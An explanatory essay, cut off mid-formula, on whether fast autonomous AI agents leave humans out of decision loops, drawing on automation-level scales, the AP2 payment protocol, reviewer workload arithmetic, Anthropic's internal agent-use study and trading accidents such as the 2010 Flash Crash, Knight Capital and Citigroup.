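# Whether fast autonomous AI agents can leave humans out of decision loops

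## What a decision loop is and what people do in one

A decision loop is the repeated cycle of gathering information, analysing it, choosing and acting. A shopper goes through this cycle when watching the price of some headphones, judging when it has fallen far enough and buying them, as does an air traffic controller when spacing out aircraft before landing. Software has long handled parts of these loops, but AI agents can handle a whole one. These are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by taking actions themselves, such as running commands, sending messages or buying things. They already act faster than people can review their work, and they are getting better at guessing what people would have chosen. Whether people still have anything to add depends on what they contributed before.

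### One purchase, with and without a person

*Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that an agent can now fill a grocery cart and pay for it, though each retailer decides whether to allow the agent. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) sets technical rules for such purchases. Google contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. AP2's *Flow Examples* describe two versions of such a purchase.

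When the user is present, the agent assembles a cart, the merchant signs a record of its exact contents, and the agent picks a means of payment. A separate screen shows the user the purchase, checks her identity, perhaps by fingerprint, and creates a signed authorisation for that one cart. The company that holds her payment details verifies the authorisation and issues a payment token. The merchant checks the authorisation against the cart again and takes the payment. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the software behind the consent screen may not contain a language model, because the protocol treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker.

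A user who won't be present for a purchase signs a set of limits in advance. The agent later finds a cart that seems to fit them, signs for it with its own key, and presents both the signed limits and the signed cart. Conventional code at the merchant and the payment company then checks the purchase against each limit. If the code can't determine whether the purchase meets a limit, the merchant can return an error, and the user has to come back and approve the exact cart.

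A person is *in* the loop if she must approve each action, *on* the loop if she watches and can intervene, and *out* of the loop if she has no part while the system runs. A shopper using an AI agent is in the loop if she signs for each cart and out of it if she signs limits and leaves, although her limits still bind the agent.

Amazon's Auto Buy feature falls between the two. In Amazon's example, a shopper asks it to "Buy this dress when it drops to $75." She ticks a box to consent, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon's shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you*, and the software then checks the price every 30 minutes. When the price reaches the target, the software places the order, notifies her and gives her 24 hours to cancel. She is on the loop for that day if she reads the notice. The request can stay active for six months, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus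 price alerts*, and by then she may have forgotten it. AP2's designers recommend that an advance authorisation expire as soon as the task allows.

A person on the loop needs a way to stop the system. A kill switch is a control that immediately stops a system's actions. A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts activity that crosses a measured limit, even if nobody is watching.

Older research uses "out of the loop" more widely. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley apply the phrase to people who monitor an automated system, and even to people whose job is to accept or reject a computer's actions. In that sense, the shopper who approves every cart is already out of the loop. Kaber and Endsley are describing how engaged a person is, whereas "in", "on" and "out" as defined above describe her formal position. The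 difference matters because a person can have the power to approve something with very little idea of what she is approving.

### Levels and stages of automation

In 1951 a committee of the US National Research Council, planning for air traffic control, listed what people do better and what machines do better. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, reports the later complaint that such lists encourage engineers to look for places where a machine can replace a person. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a finer scale, with ten levels, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not. The ten levels are paraphrased below, each illustrated with a purchase.

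| Level | Division of work | In a purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides and acts without help | She searches and pays by herself |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options | She gets every matching pair of headphones |
| 3 | The computer shortens the list | She gets three pairs |
| 4 | The computer recommends one option | She gets one pair, and orders it if she likes |
| 5 | The computer acts if the person approves | The agent orders after she agrees |
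| 6 | The computer acts unless the person vetoes in time | The agent orders in an hour unless she objects |
| 7 | The computer acts, then must tell the person | The agent orders and sends a notice |
| 8 | The computer acts and tells the person if she asks | She learns of the order by checking her account |
| 9 | The computer acts and chooses whether to tell her | The agent reports only orders it classes as unusual |
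| 10 | The computer decides and acts, ignoring the person | The agent orders and reports nothing |

The person is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6. Her role at level 7 depends on whether she can still undo the action. Auto Buy notifies her of an order after placing it, as at level 7, but she can cancel it for a limited period, which is close to the veto she has at level 6. If an agent sends a confidential email and then tells her, she can no longer stop it.

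Cummings notes that the scale mostly measures who has authority over the final decision, and that critics fault it for dividing work between person and computer without considering how they might work together. A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the computer has taken over. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens separated the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation, so a designer can remove a person from one stage and keep them in another.

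In Cummings's account of the 2009 airliner landing on the Hudson River, the captain chose the river over a nearby airport after the aircraft lost its engines. When an Airbus A320 has no engine power, its flight computers trim the aircraft, calculate the best gliding speed and adjust the pitch for landing, which pilots find hard to hold by hand. The captain made the decision, and the computers did much of the work of carrying it out. The roles are reversed when a driver follows a navigation app, because the app picks the route and the driver steers.

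Auto Buy automates three of the stages by collecting the prices, comparing them with the target and placing the order. The shopper still makes the decision, but she makes it weeks early, before she knows what else will be on sale or whether she will still want the dress. Many shoppers seem to accept automation at some stages but not others. *Consumers want AI to help them shop, but not to take over* (Sandle, 2026) reports that European consumers are comfortable with advice from AI, but most are not ready to give an agent control of their money.

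How well people perform depends partly on which stages of the loop they handle. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment on a dynamic control task in which people and computers did worse when they generated options jointly than when either did so alone. Letting the computer select among the options reduced the operators' workload and improved their situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what is happening in a system, what it means and what is likely to come next, but raised overall performance only slightly.

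*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treats it as the developer's decision. An agent's autonomy doesn't follow automatically from its capability, because a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action or let a weak one run alone on a simple task.

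### What a person contributes

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to several origins. Aviation contributed the idea of a person who prevents harm. Debates about autonomous weapons added a person who authorises consequential actions, and machine learning added one whose responses help to train the model. Anyone asking whether a person is still necessary has to say which of these jobs they mean. For agents, it helps to distinguish four jobs a person might do.

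People in a decision loop can catch an AI agent's errors. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Claude found suppliers for drinks the staff wanted, but also lost money, selling novelty metal cubes below cost and giving steep discounts to employees who asked. A manager who glanced at the price list would probably have stopped the cube sales. Anthropic later repeated the experiment with better models and better oversight tools, including a second agent acting as "CEO", and results in its own offices improved substantially. The second agent's role shows that a checker need not be human, although Anthropic changed several things at once, so the improvement was not necessarily all due to that agent. The same system then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where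 it gave away a games console.

People catch some errors because they have information the system lacks. Cummings points out that optimisation software uses only the variables its designers thought of, so a route planner may send drivers towards an accident they have just heard about. But people also miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

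**Supplying preferences.** If an agent buys a shopper the blue dress when she wanted the black one, checking the order may not reveal the mistake, because only she knew which one she wanted. In the role Feng and colleagues call the user as consultant, the agent plans and does the work but turns to the user for feedback, preferences and general direction. An agent might instead rely on preference prediction, which means using data about a person to estimate what she would choose, without asking her. Deferral means handing her the decision rather than acting on that estimate.

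**Giving authority.** Payment systems are built on the assumption that a person clicks "buy", and AP2's designers ask how anyone can verify that a user authorized an agent to make a particular purchase. An agent may choose exactly what the user wants and still have no authority to buy it.

Somebody has to answer for a bad purchase by explaining it and perhaps paying for it. Under AP2, signed authorisations and receipts can serve in a dispute as evidence of what the user and each company saw. A person can answer for a decision she did not make, as employers often do, but it is harder to justify blaming someone whose approval was a formality. This is why human involvement should be meaningful, which means that the person has the information, time, ability and authority to change the outcome.

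### When a person is redundant

A person is redundant in a decision loop if removing her would leave the decisions and their results unchanged or better. This can be tested by comparing two runs of the same process, one with her and one without, keeping the agent and any automated checks the same. The agent's proposal must go ahead in the run without her, because if the process stops for lack of her signature, the test shows only that a signature is required.

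The comparison also has to cover many decisions, since a good reviewer changes nothing most of the time. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 office orders, and ten are mistakes that would waste $50 each. The reviewer catches six, which saves $300, but she also refuses 20 sensible orders, and each refusal costs $5 in delay. Her net benefit is $200. At 15 seconds an order, the review takes four hours and ten minutes, so the firm does better without her if her time costs more than $48 an hour. If a better agent makes only five mistakes, and she catches three and refuses as many sensible orders as before, that threshold drops to $12 an hour, though she is no worse at her job. But if each mistake would cost $5,000, she is worth employing with either agent. Whether a reviewer is redundant in this sense therefore depends on her job, the agent and the stakes.

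A person may change decisions without improving them, for example by swapping one good brand for another. Her presence may also improve results even if she refuses nothing. Anthropic's employees might have asked for fewer discounts if a manager had been standing beside the vending machine. The arithmetic above also leaves out who has authority and who answers for the result. A reviewer who doesn't improve the orders may still be the only one entitled to spend the money.

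Whether agents make people redundant depends on whether people can keep up with the agent, whether they improve the result if they can, and whether their participation matters even if they don't improve it. Measurements of speed and accuracy can largely settle the first two questions, but the third needs an argument about what people are entitled to decide.

### Two positions on overseeing agents

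Much of the dispute concerns the approval prompt, an agent's request that a person allow or refuse one action before the agent carries it out. People who face many similar prompts tend to stop looking closely at what they approve, which is called approval fatigue. Both camps accept that this happens but disagree about how to fix it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight fails because developers build agents without considering the person who oversees them. Developers measure success by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat oversight as separate. The user has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each step is safe, using an interface built around how the agent works. They add that long use of such systems weakens the skills oversight requires. They want developers to add deliberate pauses and displays that help people regain situation awareness, and employers to rotate reviewers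 and train them to recognise fatigue.

Others argue that automated checks should take over routine approval and leave people the unusual cases. AP2's person-absent purchase already works roughly this way. Code checks each cart against the signed limits and calls the shopper back when it cannot decide. This outlook has a long history in engineering. Cummings wrote in 2014 that many control engineers saw the human as "a mere disturbance in the system" that should be designed out.

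Whether an agent can act without a human approver depends largely on how fully people can write down in advance what a careful approver would look for. A price limit is easy to state, and code will check the thousandth order against it as strictly as the first. An instruction like "nothing my mother would find tacky" is harder to put in a signed authorisation, and an agent that tries to apply it still has to guess what the shopper would have said.

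## Time and workload: when agents outrun their reviewers

A reviewer can keep up with AI agents only if she has enough time for each action and enough total time for all of them. These two conditions are easy to confuse because a fast agent makes both harder to meet, but a reviewer can meet one and not the other.

### The timing condition

A person can prevent a harm only if noticing, understanding, deciding and acting take less time than remains before the action becomes irreversible:

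$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{remaining}}$$

Suppose an agent will place a final order in an hour unless the shopper objects. She looks at her phone after 50 minutes, takes five more to see that the agent has picked the wrong dress, one to decide against it and one to find the cancel button. She cancels with three minutes to spare. If she had looked after 55 minutes, the order would have gone through. Nearly all of the 57 minutes passed before she looked at her phone, so a clearer order page would hardly have helped her.

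Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since she may have plenty of time and still choose badly. The condition also matters less when an agent uses an approval prompt, because the agent does nothing until she answers. If she is slow, the result is delay, which is usually less serious than harm. But a prompt only helps when the situation allows for delay, so it works for a shopping agent that can wait overnight but not for a car heading for a stationary lorry.

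Research on automated cars gives an idea of how long people need to take over from a machine. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies of drivers who had to take back control. The studies timed each driver from the alert, or from the event on the road, to the moment she braked, steered or pressed a button. In that time she had to perceive the signal, make sense of it, choose a response, and get her hands and feet back in place. The studies reported 520 average times from 4,556 participants, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

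Much of the variation came from what drivers were doing beforehand. They took an average of 3.61 seconds to take over when holding a device such as a phone and 2.54 seconds when not. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment, so studies that repeat the task may underestimate how long people would take on an ordinary drive. Drivers took over about 1.4 seconds faster with an alert they could hear or feel than with one they could only see, though few studies tested this directly.

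Drivers also took over more slowly when they had more time. They averaged 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations and 3.95 in the least urgent, and the slowest group had a 60-second countdown. People with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats before they take the wheel. Some of the studies found that drivers under pressure braked or steered dangerously hard, so a quick response isn't necessarily a good one. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise engineers to give drivers more time, for instance with longer-range sensors, and not to treat a short takeover time as a goal in itself.

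Designers can't use these averages to decide how much time is safe. Crashes depend on the slowest drivers, such as one who has fallen asleep, and the averages leave out participants who never responded. Nearly all the studies also took place in simulators, where drivers were in no physical danger. Liang (2025) argues that a single fixed time allowance doesn't suit drivers who differ so much, and proposes predicting each takeover time and adding a buffer.

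Someone reviewing an AI agent will often need longer than a driver to understand the situation. The driver can see the road and already knows how to drive, but a reviewer who returns to an agent after an hour has to work out what it has been doing. At 250 words a minute, she can read about 83 words in 20 seconds, which is enough for a command but perhaps not enough to find out the agent's reason for running it.

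### The workload condition

Even if a reviewer has enough time to check each action on its own, there may be too many actions for her to check them all. Over any long period, the number of requests multiplied by the average time each one takes to review has to be less than the time she has.

Suppose a reviewer oversees five agents, each of which sends her 30 requests an hour, and she spends 20 seconds on each request. The 150 requests take 50 minutes, so she is busy 83% of the time. But they don't arrive evenly spaced, so a queue builds up whenever several come at once. In a simple queue, the average time from request to answer is one hour divided by the difference between the number of requests she can handle in an hour (180) and the number that arrive (150). That comes to two minutes, including the 20 seconds she spends on the review.

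| Agents | Requests an hour | Share of her time needed | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 17% | An answer takes 24 seconds on average |
| 4 | 120 | 67% | An answer takes 1 minute |
| 5 | 150 | 83% | An answer takes 2 minutes |
| 6 | 180 | 100% | The queue grows without limit |
| 20 | 600 | 333% | She can review at most 30% of requests |

Adding a fifth agent doubles the delay, and adding a sixth leaves her no spare time to clear a backlog. Even with five agents, about 8% of requests take more than five minutes to get an answer. If each action goes ahead after five minutes unless she objects, around a dozen an hour will go ahead before she has finished reviewing them. Overload can therefore make her fail the timing condition on actions she could easily have stopped if they had come one at a time.

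The model assumes a single reviewer who never takes a break and handles requests in order of arrival. Requests arrive independently and at random, and review times vary randomly around an average of 20 seconds, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If every review took exactly 20 seconds, the average with five agents would fall from 120 seconds to 70. If several agents ran into the same broken website at once, their requests would bunch together and the average would rise. However the requests arrive, she can review at most 180 an hour at 20 seconds each.

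The model also assumes that agents keep raising new requests while old ones wait. If each agent stops until it gets an answer, the queue can't grow longer than the number of agents. If 20 agents each work for two minutes before asking for approval, and the reviewer still answers 180 requests an hour, each agent gets nine answers an hour and waits four minutes and 40 seconds for each one. She sees every action, but the agents are idle 70% of the time and together do as much work as six agents working without pause.

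An overloaded reviewer can let actions through unseen or leave agents idle. She can also cut her reviews to ten seconds, which doubles her capacity in theory, but her attention is likely to be fading by then.

Slow agents can also overwhelm the reviewer. A company with 600 agents that each propose one action an hour would overwhelm her as much as 20 busy ones, even if she had a week after each action to cancel it.

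### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

In October 2026 Anthropic published data on agent use across the company. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) combined staff and usage records with surveys, calendars and 17 interviews. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked.

That ratio depends heavily on how Wilmers and colleagues counted hours. Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study, explains that agent hours cover only sessions that employees ran themselves, not agents running on their own. The hours include the time a model spends generating output and using tools, but not waits of more than 30 minutes. Wilmers and colleagues added up the hours of subagents, which an agent launches to do parts of a task, so four subagents running in parallel for an hour count as four hours.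 They assumed that each employee works 40 hours a week, which is probably too low for a fast-growing AI company. In the research organisation alone, the ratio was 19 to 1.

Agents nonetheless spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person's input, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*.

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need just to read what their agents wrote. They converted tokens, the word fragments a model produces, into words at 0.75 words per token, and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the weekly results for four groups of employees.

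| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

There are only 168 hours in a week, so the engineers and researchers can't oversee the work by reading everything. An engineer may instead review it by running the tests, reading a summary and looking closely at one risky function. But it usually takes longer to understand a page of code than to read a page of prose, so the estimate is little help in judging how long a good review would take.

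The study has some evidence on whether the unread output did damage. Park reports that code written by agents was no more likely to be deleted or reverted later than handwritten code that the same person had submitted in the same month to the same part of the codebase. This is reassuring about ordinary bugs, but engineers may have given agents the easier tasks, and an undiscovered flaw doesn't lead anyone to delete the code.

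Employees have responded by spending more effort on managing agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". It includes writing reusable instructions for agents, planning and reviewing other agents' work, and building dashboards to monitor them. Its share of interactive sessions rose from 10% to 22%, and Hochstein puts it at 29% for infrastructure, the highest of any group. These figures come from an automated classifier that read one-line summaries of 2,000 chats, so they measure shares of Claude use rather than working time. Some employees have also delegated part of the supervision to an agent that sorts requests from other agents.

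Sorting requests matters because agents are bad at showing which ones are urgent. One engineer in the study compared them to children who sound just as upset about an unopened juice box as about a bleeding finger. Suppose a tenth of the requests in the five-agent queue above are urgent and go straight to the front. Urgent requests would get an answer in 38 seconds on average instead of two minutes, and the others would take only nine seconds longer. The reviewer wouldn't have to work any faster, but something would have to reliably identify the urgent requests.

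Anthropic is an unusual employer because it makes the agents it studied and tripled in size within a year. It also released no raw data that outsiders could check. Other firms may be moving in the same direction, though. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI.

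### What idle agents show

The 80% figure shows that agents usually finish their part well before a person returns to them, but not what the person was doing in the meantime. She may have been struggling through another agent's output, or she may have been at lunch or in one of the meetings that now take up 20% more of the median employee's time than a year ago. The figure also doesn't show that her answer improved anything.

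Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may not matter much. If an idle agent costs little and an idle employee costs a lot, a sensible company will run more agents than its staff can keep busy.

It can be a good sign for oversight when agents spend much of their time waiting. The 20 agents in the example that stop for approval were idle 70% of the time because the reviewer saw every action. If they could proceed without approval, both the idle time and the review would disappear. A more useful measure would be the share of consequential actions that a person could have stopped in time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* takes a step towards this by proposing to track how well people can oversee agents' actions and intervene in them.

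Taking people out of the process doesn't end the waiting either. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a night in which agents built 11 features for his iPhone app in 14.6 hours. Another agent approved the plans, and two AI reviewers checked each change. The model was working only 26% of the time, partly because the agents had to wait for software. Blahunka's log counts tests and builds separately from the model's work, while Anthropic's agent hours include tool use, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. After a few changes to the process, the next run produced twice as many features. A company that blames its staff for every delay may remove a useful reviewer when the real problem is the test suite.

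### Whether speed alone excludes people

Nobody can stop an agent mid-action if it acts in a tenth of a second. But the timing condition depends on when the action becomes irreversible, which can be long after the agent has finished. Amazon's Auto Buy can place an order instantly, and the shopper still has 24 hours to cancel it. An engineer can revert a bad code change the next morning. If someone can fully undo an action, she can review it afterwards, however fast the agent acted.

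Many actions are only partly reversible. The manager of Anthropic's vending machine could have corrected the price of the metal cubes in the morning, but couldn't have recovered the money lost on those sold overnight. Mistakes also get harder to undo as other work builds on them. An agent that takes 30 actions an hour will take 240 in an eight-hour night, and if the third was wrong, the reviewer may have to undo most of the rest. Good tools for undoing actions give the reviewer more time to catch mistakes, but they can't reverse a disclosure once a customer has read a confidential email.

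Reviewing afterwards doesn't reduce the workload either. With 20 agents, she can still check only 30% of their actions. If she picks them at random, she will miss 70% of one-off mistakes, including disastrous ones. But if an agent makes the same mistake ten times, there is a 97% chance that her sample will include at least one instance.

People can also set limits beforehand for a computer to enforce at its own speed, as with the signed limits in AP2. Software teams can do something similar. *How we made claude.ai 3x faster in two weeks* (Wang, Attard and G., 2026) describes a sprint in which Anthropic's engineers and Claude shipped 3,000 changes under guardrails. A single reviewer working two 40-hour weeks would have had 96 seconds for each change. However, page speed is unusually well suited to automatic limits because it is easy to measure.

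Limits need to cover the total as well as each action. If 20 agents together place 600 orders an hour and no order may exceed $50, they can still spend $30,000 in an hour. With an additional cap of $500 a day, they can waste at most $500 before someone looks, though a foolish purchase within the cap still goes through.

Speed shuts people out of a decision when the action is irreversible, nobody could have set an adequate limit in advance, and waiting would defeat the purpose. People can often choose to add a delay. Most emails can sit in an outbox for ten minutes without any loss, which gives a person time to stop one if she is watching. But in a market where prices move in under a second, a ten-minute pause would mean missing the trade.

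## What happened when trading became faster than people

Stock and futures trading has been faster than people can react for years. Algorithms handled 92% of US share volume in 2019, according to *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025). Most trading algorithms follow fixed rules and are far simpler than AI agents, but their accidents are unusually well documented because regulators investigate them and exchanges record every trade.

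### How an algorithm trades

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of the prices at which traders are offering to buy and sell. A limit order names the worst price a trader will accept, and waits in the book if nobody will trade at that price. A market order trades immediately at the best prices available. Suppose buyers have limit orders for 100 shares at $10.00, 200 at $9.98 and 300 at $9.90. A market order to sell 500 shares fills the first two orders and part of the third, so the price falls 1% at once. In a more liquid market, one with more orders waiting, the same sale would hardly move the price.

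According to the CFTC, the US regulator of futures markets, an algorithmic strategy sets the timing, price and quantity of orders in advance. If a fund wants to sell 100,000 shares, a person picks an algorithm, gives it a target and starts it. Every minute, one common kind sells a fixed percentage of the market's volume in the previous minute. At 9%, it sells 900 shares after a minute in which 10,000 were traded.

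Nobody approves the 900 shares. People design the algorithm, set its limits, watch what it does and shut it down if it goes wrong, so they are on the loop at best.

### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down 4% fell another 5–6% in minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary of the official report by the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading.

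At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies, worth about $4.1 billion in total. It used an algorithm that sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and the sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

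High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very fast and hold little at any one time, probably bought the first contracts. Then they began selling, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived. Whoever chose the algorithm had in effect assumed that a busy market could absorb more selling. In about 15 seconds, the high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with, while the price fell 1.7%.

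At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-mini trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains how the safeguard worked. Many traders leave stop orders, which become sales once the price drops to a set level, so one sale can trigger the next. If such a chain would have moved the E-mini more than six index points, the exchange stopped executing trades but still let traders submit, change and cancel orders. It then restarted trading with an auction, as it does each morning. The E-mini reopened at 1056.75 and rose to 1097 within three minutes, according to CME's testimony to the US Senate (Duffy 2010).

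Five seconds is hardly enough for a person to find out why prices are collapsing, when drivers need nearly three just to take back the wheel. But a program can easily recalculate in that time, and buyers with orders ready can send them. The market needed those buyers because the fund was selling 75,000 contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the firms that normally bridge the gap between buyers and sellers never held more than 6,000 between them.

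It is hard to say how much of the recovery the pause caused, since there was only one crash and the exchange that praises the pause also designed it. The fund's role is also disputed. It had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and sold most of the rest while the price was rising. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* quotes a statement defending the trades on this basis. Nearly six years later, WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* still listed rival explanations, including high-frequency trading, typing errors and a futures trader in London.

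While the E-mini was recovering, a second crisis hit individual shares, and pauses seem to have made this one worse. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop after a sharp price move so that staff could assess the situation. Staff had to judge whether the prices were real or a data error, whether exchanges would later cancel the trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Many firms reduced their trading or withdrew. Some went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could keep up with only a few securities.

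Each firm's decision to stop trading was sensible, but together these decisions left some shares with almost no buyers. Many sales went through at a penny a share or less because the only bids left were placeholders that nobody had expected to be used. CME's pause had stopped and restarted all E-mini trading for everyone at the same time, whereas the firms stopped separately while other people's sell orders kept arriving.

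Most prices had returned to normal by 3 p.m. That evening the exchanges and the industry's own regulator cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. They let trades with smaller price differences stand, including sales at a 50% discount.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost over $460 million in 45 minutes because of a software update. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it happened.

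Knight's order router split customers' orders, known as parent orders, into smaller child orders that it sent to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to detect when a parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the code and didn't retest Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the code, and Knight had no rule requiring a colleague to check.

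At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems began sending staff emails that mentioned an error, "Power Peg disabled". The systems sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to prevent the accident. But Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server. Without the counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders after those orders had been filled. The router made 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second.

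Senior staff noticed early on that a large position was building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits, raised no automatic alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. Since the account collected positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly trace them. They tried to diagnose the fault while the router kept trading, and in one attempted fix they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on Power Peg on those servers too.

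Knight's staff noticed the problem in time but took too long to understand it. They could have disconnected the router without a full diagnosis. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for such an incident, and that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Nobody could have reviewed 1,500 trades a second, but a person could have prevented most of the loss by disconnecting the router after five minutes.

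A working limit on the size of Knight's positions would have stopped the router even sooner. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. These positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a $2 million limit connected to the router would have tripped almost immediately. A limit that tight might also have interrupted normal business at such a large broker, but even a $500 million limit would have stopped the router within about three and a half minutes.

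### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

The Citigroup accident began when a person made a typing error, which they had several chances to catch. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the timeline.

A trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. At 8:54 a.m. the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. This created an order to sell 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

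The trader checked the total in only one field, which should have multiplied the units by the index price. Because a data feed was down, the field multiplied them by –1 instead and displayed –58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

Next a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override all the warnings that could be overridden, and chose to override them without reading the full list. One of the warnings concerned the total value of the order, but because of the missing data it showed only that the value couldn't be found. A final box showed about $196 billion, the value of the orders that the automatic blocks hadn't stopped, and the trader clicked "OK".

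The orders went to an algorithm that split them up to sell over the rest of the day. As they arrived, 284 alerts appeared on a monitoring screen within six seconds. Another desk was watching the screen because planned leave had left the usual team short of staff. That desk didn't escalate the alerts. It noticed the market was falling, and rang other trading desks and checked the news to find out why. A separate monitoring team's software had filtered out all but eight of the alerts, and that team emailed about them 20 minutes after the incident was over.

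At 9:07 the trader looked at a different screen, which showed the firm's overall risk. The trader expected a positive position of about $1.1 billion and saw a negative one of $800 million, growing quickly. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10:30. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares had fallen about 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million.

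| What stopped the order | Value of shares |
|---|---|
| Automatic blocks that the trader couldn't override | $248 billion |
| Missing data and closed markets | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions once selling had begun | $163 billion |
| The trader's cancellation | $24.6 billion |
| Nothing: Citigroup sold the shares | $1.4 billion |

The automatic controls stopped about 94% of the order by value, and the warnings that relied on a person's judgment stopped none of it. But the trader then saw one number that was obviously wrong and stopped most of what the controls had missed. The trader had time because the algorithm sold slowly. If it had sent everything to market at 8:56, a cancellation 14 minutes later would have been useless.

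Citigroup had blocked oversized baskets at its New York desk since 2013, but it didn't extend the block to London until 11 days after the accident. The London limit was $4 billion, which would have stopped the $444 billion order but is 69 times the $58 million the trader meant to sell. An order with one extra zero, for $580 million, would have passed the block and produced another warning that the trader could override.

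### Price jumps too short for anyone to stop

In all three accidents people had at least a few minutes to react. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, looked for events that gave people no time at all. They searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for cases where a price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 such jumps, both up and down.

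The jumps also seemed to change character at about the speed of human reactions. The sizes of jumps lasting over a second followed a power law, a pattern common in financial prices in which large moves are rare but less rare than a bell curve would predict. The pattern broke down when Johnson and colleagues included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or upward spikes shorter than about 950. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate. The researchers concluded that below this threshold the market shifts from a mixture of people and machines to machines alone.

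Their explanation is a model of $N$ traders who each hold a few strategies, watch the last $m$ price movements and use whichever strategy has recently worked best. The model contains $2^{m+1}$ different strategies, so what matters is the ratio

$$\frac{2^{m+1}}{N}$$

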